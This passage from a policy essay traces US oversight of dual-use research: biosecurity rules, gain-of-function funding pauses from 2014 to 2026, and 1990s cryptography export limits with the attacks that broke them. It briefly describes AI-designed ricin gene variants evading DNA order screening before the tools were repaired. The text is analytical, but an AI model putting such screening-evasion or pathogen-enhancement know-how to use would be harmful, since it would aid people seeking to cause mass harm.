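While the board was meeting on March 29, the White House released a policy meant to catch such work earlier. The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) told federal agencies to review the research that they conducted or funded. "Dual use research of concern" meant work that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture or national security. To save agencies from examining every biology project, the policy limited the review to 15 agents and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, Ebola, anthrax, plague and smallpox. The work also had to have, or be likely to have, at least one of seven effects:

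- making the agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- helping it survive or spread
- changing which hosts it infects
- making hosts more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Agencies had 60 days to count the projects that met these conditions and 90 days to report which were of concern and how they would reduce the risks. They were to start with milder steps, such as changing the experiment, adding safety measures or agreeing how to communicate the results. If those were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it. Officials had evidently learned that export law might apply if publication was restricted, because they warned of this in a footnote, but the policy still had no system for sharing redacted details.

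Early review is fairer to scientists, who would otherwise learn of an objection only after years of work. It also gives officials more options, since an agency can redesign an experiment before it begins. But the policy covered only federally funded research, and Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, objected that it did not require review by people without a stake in the research. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a role in oversight, but they had a stake in the research too.

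Lists of named agents also miss new risks. The 15 agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had caused an international outbreak in 2003, so an agency could have funded work to make SARS more transmissible without review under this policy. The list did not clearly cover even a hybrid like Kawaoka's, which was mostly a less harmful flu virus. Export lists have the same problem. Millett and Rutten (2020), in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, found that lists based on biological classification left it unnecessarily unclear how controls applied to the virus that causes Covid-19. They suggested using genetic sequence, disease or what an organism can do to define what is controlled.

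A definition based on function would cover unfamiliar agents, but someone would have to predict what an experiment will produce. Even Fouchier's own group was surprised by its success, according to van der Bruggen. A list is easier to apply because a grant officer only has to check a name. The two approaches work best together, with automatic review for listed agents and a broader rule for unlisted agents that might have the same effects.

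In November 2012, NSABB tried to define which bird flu findings might justify limits on publication. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) asked whether the research had produced a strain that could do substantial harm, whether the danger was near, whether countermeasures were inadequate, and whether misuse would take little further information or skill. The board did not decide whether a paper had to meet all four conditions. It also suggested that scientists might delay publication until countermeasures were widely available.

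### Repairing DNA screening before publication

Researchers at Microsoft later followed a similar course with a finding about AI. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for genes that encode dangerous proteins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Bruce Wittmann and David Baker used AI to produce altered versions of the gene for ricin, a poison, and tested whether four companies would detect them. Almost all the potentially harmful sequences passed the checks, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). In October 2023 they showed their paper to the official in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council, who advised against distributing it.

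The researchers spent the next two years working with screening companies and other specialists to repair the tools. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the result in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), after companies had installed updated software. On average, the repaired tools caught about 97% of the altered sequences most likely to work like the original protein. The early ricin test and this larger one used different samples, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of the improvement. The remaining 3% also matters because a malicious buyer needs only one sequence to pass.

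The screening tools had a weakness much like the 2012 policy's, because they checked for known proteins and missed altered versions. The fix helps them detect those variants, but predicting which entirely new proteins could be dangerous remains a significant challenge, as one expert told the Science Media Centre.

The flaw could be repaired before publication because it was in software, and the few companies that could fix it were easy to identify. This was not possible for H5N1, because its countermeasures were vaccines, drugs and surveillance, which take years to improve. A two-year delay would have kept useful information from the people working on those countermeasures.

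The way the researchers shared their data is easier to copy. They published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation in Geneva. It checks who is asking and why, and releases material in tiers according to its hazard. The board wanted a similar system in 2012, but no US agency would run one. Tiered access does not remove the legal obstacle, because data that scientists withhold from the public can lose the exemption for open research. A foreign researcher who passes every check may therefore still need an export licence.

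## Funding pauses: gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2026

A government that pays for research can stop an experiment long before anyone writes a paper about it. On October 17, 2014, two years after the H5N1 papers came out, the US government stopped releasing new money for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome). The pause was supposed to last less than a year but lasted 38 months. President Trump ordered a second suspension in May 2025. It covered many more kinds of research and was still in force when new rules came out in July 2026.

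### The accidents behind the 2014 pause

The 2014 pause followed a series of laboratory accidents rather than a new scientific finding. That year the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accidentally exposed laboratory workers to anthrax and sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a harmless strain. NIH found vials of smallpox forgotten in a freezer for 50 years, according to Infowarrior's *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a republished news report. In official answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said the accidents had made it reassess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research.

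None of these mistakes in handling and storage came from a gain-of-function experiment. They were still relevant because they showed that staff at leading government laboratories made serious errors. If such errors are more common than officials had thought, an enhanced virus is more likely to escape, and it could do far more harm than anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from person to person. So it was reasonable to look first at the experiments where an accident would be worst.

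But the pause barely affected the agencies that had made the mistakes. An internal CDC board reviewed the agency's projects, which concerned vaccines and resistance to antiviral drugs, and decided that the pause covered none of them, according to the minutes of a November meeting of NSABB (2014), the biosecurity board that had advised on the H5N1 papers. The Department of Agriculture decided the same about its bird flu research, because that research involved poultry and the pause concerned mammals. A White House official told NSABB that the only affected projects he knew of were about 18 funded by NIH.

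### What the pause caught

The U.S. Government (2014) announcement covered projects "reasonably anticipated" to make one of the three kinds of virus more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. It included every influenza virus, even mild ones. It excluded computer modelling, work on isolated genes that could not produce an infectious virus, and tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to enhance them. Officials stopped work under government contracts but asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

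NIH sent letters asking the leaders of the 18 projects to assess whether the pause applied. KBIA (2014) reported that Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told NSABB that her letter had ordered a halt to projects that included surveillance of flu viruses already in circulation. The announcement had explicitly exempted such work, so in this case the error was in the letters. NIH sent clarifications to everyone who had received a letter.

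Research on animal models exposed a problem with the definition. To test a MERS drug or vaccine, scientists need an animal that gets sick from the virus, and they may have to adapt the virus until it makes mice sick. This work meets the definition because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, although the adapted virus may be no more dangerous to people. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the board that no animal model for MERS existed, even though the disease was causing outbreaks in the Middle East.

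Researchers affected by the pause could ask for an exception. To grant one, the head of the funding agency had to state in writing that the work was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". At NIH, a request went from a programme officer to an internal committee, then to the head of the institute concerned and then to the NIH director. Root (2014) reported in *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* that NIH had allowed some MERS and flu studies to resume by late December.

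The pause ultimately affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ten received exceptions. That nearly half passed a test that sounds very demanding suggests that the definition caught a lot of work the government badly wanted done. Less flatteringly, it may reflect that NIH had chosen to fund these projects and was inclined to think them important. For scientists on the other 11 projects, the pause amounted to a cancellation. Francis Collins, the NIH director, said those studies were "probably obsolete" by the end and that researchers who wanted to resume would probably have to submit new proposals, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

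### The Gryphon risk-benefit assessment

The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy based on a study of the risks and benefits. Officials allowed six months for expert advice and three months to write the policy. NSABB drew up a framework for the study, which NIH commissioned from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm.

Rocco Casagrande, who led the work, presented it to the board in January 2016. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts. The first estimated the risk of laboratory accidents numerically. The second assessed theft and deliberate misuse and was only partly numerical, presumably because there are no good statistics on attempts to steal viruses. The third assessed benefits. Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2024)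 lists a separate assessment of the risk from published information, which had been the main worry about the H5N1 papers.

Gryphon estimated how much more dangerous it is to work with a modified virus than with the natural one. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory working on an ordinary flu strain has a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic, and one working on a modified strain has a five-in-a-million chance. A comparative study would report that the modification multiplies the risk by five. This ratio can be right even if both probabilities are wrong. For example, if the analysts underestimated how often staff infect themselves, both probabilities would be too low by the same factor, and the ratio would not change.

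Officials cannot tell from a ratio alone whether the risk is acceptable. A better vaccine may justify a fivefold increase in a tiny risk, but would not justify one in a moderate risk. The decision rule requires the absolute probability, which the comparative method avoids estimating. The study covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, so its results are a poor guide to research on other pathogens. Gryphon's separate presentation on gaps in the analysis is among the documents in Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024).

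In 2016 NSABB proposed extra oversight for a small subset of experiments, those that might produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It called these "gain-of-function research of concern". The proposal was narrower than the pause, which had covered any expected increase in either property.

The assessment did not settle the argument about benefits. Ten years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts for *High Risk Research* (2026). Seven thought such research had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. One sceptic said that vaccines respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a mutation made in a laboratory will ever appear there. The harm was also unproven,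 as none of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research.

Part of the delay came from gathering the evidence, which took longer than planned. Gryphon presented its results almost 15 months after the pause began. The board's working group had an updated draft, NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), ready in early May 2016, but the pause continued for another 19 months. For the second half of the pause, officials therefore had both the study and detailed advice on what to do.

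### The review framework of 2017

NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). If a proposal NIH was considering might create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", NIH had to refer it to a group of HHS reviewers. The group weighed the risks and benefits and asked whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

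By July 2025, NIH had referred four projects. The department funded three of them after researchers had changed the work or removed parts of it, and did not fund the fourth. For comparison, NIH told GAO that it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the pathogens and toxins listed in the government's dual-use policies. Four referrals in more than seven years is very few, even though most of these proposals and projects had no prospect of creating a pandemic virus.

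The low number has two plausible explanations. First, the framework clearly covered proposals to enhance pathogens that could already cause a pandemic, but it was less clear whether it covered milder viruses that an experiment might make dangerous. In 2023 GAO asked HHS to develop standard terms so that staff would identify such proposals consistently, but HHS had not done so by December 2025. Second, an NIH committee decided which proposals to refer, and it could offer to let researchers avoid the department's review by dropping the risky part. Some dangerous experiments may therefore have been dropped without being counted, in which case counting only the four referrals understates the framework's effect.

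Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because so much of the process was secret. In 2023, GAO had also asked HHS to publish information about the reviewers' expertise and how they applied their criteria, and HHS had not done that either. Health agencies were already telling the White House about the risks they found in dual-use projects and the precautions taken. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they did not publish such information because nothing required them to. Agencies could publish the number of proposals they have turned down without releasing details that could help a thief or reveal a company's secrets.

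### The 2024 policy and the order of May 2025

The Covid-19 pandemic made gain-of-function research a political issue. The United States had funded studies in Wuhan, China, that altered bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. In 2024 a House subcommittee raised the possibility that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident involving gain-of-function research, and one of GAO's eight experts considered this proven "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other scientists think the evidence points to natural spread from wild or farmed animals. The question remains unsettled, but the case for oversight does not depend on the answer, because an escaped virus could start a future pandemic either way.

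In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that would have sent more studies to special review, though it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy divided risky work into dual-use research of concern, which the 2012 policy had already covered, and research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", which required department-level review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would still get little detail about risky projects.

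The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On May 5, Trump signed an executive order meant to strengthen oversight. It gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order left it unclear whether the 2024 policy or the older ones applied to research outside the suspension, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

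The replacement was due by early September 2025 and came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

NIH began suspending projects in June 2025. It halted 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the new policy. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other suspended projects were on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

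The tuberculosis projects were probably affected because the order's definition covered any biological agent and included resistance to treatment among its seven outcomes. A laboratory developing a new tuberculosis drug needs to know how the bacteria might become resistant to it, because doctors will eventually face that resistance in patients. A pause limited to three respiratory viruses would not have affected this work.

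### The rules since July 2026

The new policy replaced the dual-use policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024 and the White House guidance behind the 2017 framework. Reviewers previously tried to make dangerous experiments safer, but agencies may no longer fund any work that counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Agencies may still fund purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern.

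The independent body that will review potentially dangerous work should normally reach a recommendation within 90 days. A 30-day review is available for declared health or agricultural emergencies and for research critical to national security. The body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would address two of the complaints about the 2017 framework.

The line between banned and reviewable work is hard to find because the United States Government does not specify where a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the seven outcomes becomes a "substantial risk". A substantial risk brings an experiment under the ban, while a non-trivial likelihood is enough to require review. In both cases the possible consequences for society must be serious. In the tuberculosis example, resistance is what the laboratory sets out to study, so the project may escape the ban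 only if officials decide that the consequences for society would be minor. The policy's own example of a serious consequence is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. This suggests that most tuberculosis work should pass, though a cautious university might not want to rely on that reading.

Universities have reason to be nervous about the policy. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report the danger can lead to the loss of current funding and a ban of up to five years on new federal money for the life sciences. Abandoning a useful experiment carries no comparable penalty, so cautious researchers will tend to avoid work that might be judged dangerous. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on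 all infectious disease research, in comments relayed by a Huxiu article. The American Society for Microbiology said it would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

Lipsitch was more ambivalent. He said the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to a report summarised in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. This seems right, because the same wording would let a strict official ban resistance research and a lenient one approve an enhanced flu virus as only potentially dangerous.

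The policy protects the development of "essential" medical products, but a broad definition can cover early vaccine research, before anyone knows whether it will lead to a product. GAO's definition, for example, covered any change to a microorganism's traits that could increase the risk of illness or death in people. GAO concluded that this included experiments on vaccines designed to spread by themselves among African wildlife and protect the animals from Ebola, although the experiments did not make Ebola more likely to reach humans. A self-spreading vaccine has its own risks and deserves a review, but an automatic ban would prevent anyone from weighing those risks against fewer Ebola outbreaks.

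NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on July 28, confirmed that the suspended projects must wait for the review body and the agencies' guidance. The review body was due by October 18. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. NIH used the shorter one, which expired on November 17, while the longer one runs until mid-January 2027. By early December there was no sign that the government had announced either the guidance or the review body. Even when it does, suspended projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous must go through the new process before they can restart.

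### Comparing the two pauses

| | Pause of October 2014 | Suspension of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Accidents in government laboratories | A presidential order, after years of dispute over Covid-19 |
| Definition | Three kinds of virus, two kinds of enhancement | Any biological agent, seven outcomes |
| Projects stopped | 21 | 40 |
| Exemption route | Written decision by the head of the agency; ten granted | Under the 2026 policy, a faster review once the review body exists |
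| Exit condition | A new policy | A new policy, agency guidance and a review body |
| Planned length | Less than a year | 120 days to replace the 2024 policy |
| Actual length | 38 months | Over 14 months until the new policy, and longer for suspended projects |

The number of suspended projects is a poor measure of how well a pause fits the risk. If half of the forty projects concerned a treatable disease that spreads slowly, the suspension was badly targeted, even though forty is a tiny share of US research on infectious disease. The 2014 definition was better targeted because it named viruses that spread through the air and could cause a pandemic, but it would have missed a dangerous experiment on any other virus. Officials could have kept the 2025 definition and limited the immediate suspension to pathogens that spread easily between people, while reviewers looked at the rest.

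Exceptions made the 2014 pause much less harmful than its length suggests. Some researchers got exceptions within about ten weeks through existing officials and committees. The faster route in the 2026 policy depended on a body the government had not yet created, so it did not help a laboratory whose work had stopped the year before.

Both pauses could end only when officials finished a policy, and both times officials missed their own deadline and faced no consequences, while researchers went without funding. The deadlines would have been more effective if funding had resumed automatically when they passed, at least for projects that reviewers had not found dangerous. Under that arrangement, however, a slow agency might fund an experiment nobody has checked, so it suits tuberculosis research better than pandemic flu research.

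Biosafety rules directly address careless handling, which caused the accidents of 2014, but neither pause did. In August 2026 NIH requested public comment on a proposal to replace its guidelines on genetically modified material with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, 2026). GAO has long recommended a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the government had not created one by December 2025.

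## Technical thresholds: the export rules on cryptography

Both funding pauses relied on definitions that required predicting what an experiment would produce. A rule based on a number avoids that difficulty. For much of the 1990s, a US company could easily export an encryption product if its secret keys were no more than 40 bits long, which anyone could check. But 40-bit keys became easier to break every year, while the limit stayed the same. Some AI laws now use a similar threshold, based on the amount of computing power used to train a model.

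### Public-key cryptography and the 1977 letter

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious research on cryptography. People who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key beforehand, for instance by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key cryptography, in which each person publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman designed a practical version, RSA, which relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Strangers could now communicate securely. This was useful for commerce, but the NSA did not welcome it because its job includes reading foreign communications.

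In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that papers at its planned symposium on cryptography might expose the IEEE and the speakers to prosecution under arms export law. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, with faculty advisers presenting some graduate students' papers to make sure of their universities' legal support, and the government took no action.

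The threat was believable because US law treated cryptography with military uses as a munition, and the export controls covered technical data as well as equipment. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that officials had applied such controls to open scientific meetings inside the United States because foreigners might hear the data there. The deemed export rule behind the Fable 5 order rests on the same idea.

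Officials could also act more directly, by ordering inventors to keep their work secret. When George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders in 1978 after protests.

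### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the dispute spread to research funding. The NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two projects, by Adleman and Rivest, would harm national security, and it suggested funding the projects itself. A front-page New York Times story followed. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau complained that mathematicians had been free from restraint until then. The foundation eventually funded both researchers. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

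The same year, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. They recommended a voluntary trial instead:

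1. The NSA would consult the technical societies and say which research areas it wanted to see.
2. Authors would send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
3. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any proposed cuts or delays as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

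Authors and journals could ignore the result of the review. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. This is a good record, but it covers only papers that authors chose to submit and doesn't show how many sensitive papers the NSA never saw. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Journals received manuscripts at the same time as the NSA, so outside referees could read a dangerous result before the agency had objected.

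The voluntary agreement among American authors worked partly because the field was small, with a few dozen researchers who mostly worked together and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also understood the papers better than almost anyone. These conditions disappeared as universities and companies around the world took up cryptography, and the habit of sending papers to the NSA faded. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle at the NSA's request, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who had never joined the agreement, and he posted it on the internet.

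### What a bit is worth

A key is a string of bits, each a one or a zero. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a two-bit key has four possible values and a three-bit key has eight. In a brute-force search, an attacker tries one key after another until the message becomes readable, which on average takes half the time needed to try them all. The table assumes 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine that a non-profit group built in 1998.

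| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Lengthening a key from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work of searching for it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Lengthening it further to 128 bits multiplies the work by another 2⁷², and the search would then take about nine billion times the age of the universe.

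The same arithmetic shows how quickly a limit on key length becomes outdated. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the same budget can search keys one bit longer every 18 months. Sixteen extra bits therefore add 24 years of protection, and another 72 add 108 years. If a limit stays at 40 bits for eight years, the keys it allows become about 40 times cheaper to break.

This calculation assumes that the attacker must try every key. With RSA, an attacker can instead find the secret key by factoring the public number. RSA keys must therefore be much longer, and better factoring methods can weaken them even if computers do not improve. *Security of E-commerce threatened by 512-bit number factorization*, from CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, reports that 25 years earlier experts expected a 512-bit number to take more than 50 billion years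 to factor.

### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 US officials and the software industry agreed on a fast route for exporting mass-market programs that used certain ciphers with keys of up to 40 bits. RSA keys in export products could generally be no longer than 512 bits. A company that wanted to sell something stronger abroad needed a licence from the State Department under the munitions rules, and would probably not get one except for a few uses such as banking.

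A 40-bit limit on exported keys makes sense only if the NSA can break a 40-bit key and criminals cannot. As computing gets cheaper, criminals become able to break it too, and the rule then leaves foreign customers exposed to them as well. Officials could have linked the limit to the cost of an attack and raised it on a schedule. But adding a bit every 18 months would have raised it to only 45 bits by 2000, so much of the weakness came from the initial limit.

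The rules also depended on the form in which someone exported a cipher. In 1994 the State Department allowed Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* to be exported freely but required a licence for a disk containing source code printed in the book. The restriction was badly targeted because it delayed a determined reader by only a few hours, the time a foreign programmer needed to type in or scan the printed code.

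Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, released the encryption program PGP for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether this was an illegal arms export. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book and people around the world were using PGP, so the government could not withdraw it, although the investigation could still frighten other programmers.

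In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials replied that he would need a licence as an arms exporter, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, the government argued that it was regulating what the code could make a computer do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. A federal judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no prompt way to have a court review a refusal.

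That decision is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeal court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A lower court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work.

### Breaking the thresholds in public

Cryptographers had been publishing estimates of the cost of searching for keys since 1977 (Diffie, foreword to *Cracking DES*, EFF 1998). Policy changed little until people broke real keys and announced how long it had taken.

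In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser, which used a 40-bit key. This took eight days on about 120 workstations and two larger machines. Netscape valued the computing time at $10,000 and pointed out that each new message would require the same effort. That was a fair defence for shopping orders, but a poor one for messages that could be worth more than $10,000 to whoever read them, such as a company's merger plans. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

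The next target was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. IBM designed it with a 56-bit key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. By early 1998, tens of thousands of computers linked over the internet had broken a DES key in 39 days, so officials could still say that an attack needed an enormous network.

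In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with one machine. The group had built the machine in less than a year for under $250,000, in a project led by Gilmore, who had posted Merkle's paper. The search was a little lucky because it took only about a quarter of the possible keys to find the right one. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives an average of four and a half days and says that the real news was how long the government had denied that such machines were possible. In January 1999 the machine and a worldwide network of volunteers found another key in under 23 hours, testing 240 billion keys a second (EFF, 1999).

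The machine was better evidence of danger than the internet searches. In EFF's announcement, Diffie explained that nobody can hide a collaboration among thousands of volunteers, so nobody could use one to attack a real secret message. But a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could keep a $250,000 machine in a basement. EFF published the full design so others could check it, but only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have broken the export rules.

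In August 1999, a team led by Herman te Riele of CWI factored a 512-bit number, showing that RSA keys at the export limit could be broken. About 300 workstations and PCs spent several months on the first stage, and a supercomputer in Amsterdam then took nine and a half days for the next, according to *Factorization of a 512-bits RSA key using the Number Field Sieve* (te Riele, 1999). The whole task took about half the computing the team had expected from earlier records. *Factorization of a 512-bit RSA modulus* (2000) notes that 512-bit keys often protected electronic commerce, "at least outside the USA".

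### The government's case for delay

The NSA had good reasons to want weak encryption abroad. Its officials feared that open research would give foreign governments codes the agency could not break, and alert them to flaws in the codes they already used. They also worried about American codes, because equipment stayed in use for decades. In the early 1980s, the NSA was designing equipment it expected to use until 2030.

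The police had a separate concern, that encryption would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise. ACM (1994), a report from a professional society for computing, describes it as a voluntary programme to improve telephone privacy while meeting the needs of law enforcement. Telephones would have strong encryption, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys. Few people bought the devices.

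Supporters of the export rules knew that a determined foreigner could get strong encryption. By December 1997 DES was available in 281 foreign products, which makes s in the decision rule high for anyone who went looking. But most people use whatever cipher comes with their software. If American companies dominated the market and shipped weak encryption, most foreign traffic would stay readable for a few more years, and that delay could be valuable even if the policy was bound to fail eventually.

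This was a reasonable argument in 1992, and nobody without access to classified records can say how much intelligence the delay produced. The argument weakened with each public demonstration, because the same weak keys exposed foreign banks, shops and subsidiaries of American companies to thieves. Officials made their position worse by understating how easily others could break DES, since customers relied on those assurances when deciding what to protect with it. In January 1996, seven cryptographers, including Diffie, Rivest and Schneier, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for existing systems and 90 bits for new ones meant to last 20 years.

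In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would let police with legal authority obtain the keys. At the end of 1998 the government dropped that condition for 56-bit products, five months after EFF had shown that someone with a modest budget could break them. In January 2000 it allowed exports of products with any key length to almost all private customers after a technical review, and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

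The 40-bit limit stayed in force for more than a year after a 40-bit key was first broken publicly, and officials then raised it only to a length that would soon be broken too. They had no schedule for raising the limit and no agreed test that would force a review. A sensible trigger would have been a public demonstration that someone without a government's resources could break a key of the permitted length for less than a set cost.

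### The weak keys that survived

Software written to comply with the export limit remained in use after the limit ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on which encryption to use. During the 1990s, engineers added deliberately weak "export-grade" options to that negotiation so that American and foreign products could communicate. After 2000 nobody needed these options, but many servers kept them for compatibility with old software. Engineers considered this safe because modern browsers no longer requested them.

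In March 2015 Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French research institute INRIA and his colleagues announced FREAK, an attack that exploited this leftover. *Attack of the week* (2015), by the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that bugs in widely used software, including Apple's, made browsers accept an export-grade RSA key they had not requested. An attacker between a user and a website could therefore force both to use a 512-bit key and break it. Researchers broke such a key from the NSA's website for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

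On the day the FREAK attack was announced, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA keys, as did 9.6% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains (Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015)). The share later fell to 6.5% for the servers overall but only to 8.5% for the popular sites, so many popular sites were slow to change a setting they had no reason to keep.

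Later that year, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues) described a related attack called Logjam. It affected Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. The researchers found that 8.4% of secure sites among the top million still allowed the 512-bit export version, and most of these relied on one of two standard prime numbers. After a week of preparatory calculation for each prime, they could break a connection in about a minute. The more common prime was added to Apache, a popular web server program, in 2005, five years after the government lifted the export limit.

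These percentages measure exposure, not how many people were harmed. An attacker also had to control part of the network between the user and the site, and FREAK worked only if the user's browser was vulnerable. Virus Bulletin thought the attack better suited to government spies than to ordinary criminals. Even so, engineers had to repair browsers and servers worldwide because of a rule that no longer existed. In *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, Adrian (2016) argued that the export regulations had directly harmed users of modern cryptography by severely weakening the design of these protocols. Many of those users were Americans, whom the limit was never supposed to affect. In the decision rule, c should therefore include the cost of removing whatever people build to comply with a restriction, even if they discover that cost 15 years later.

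### HAWK and a public process for broken ciphers

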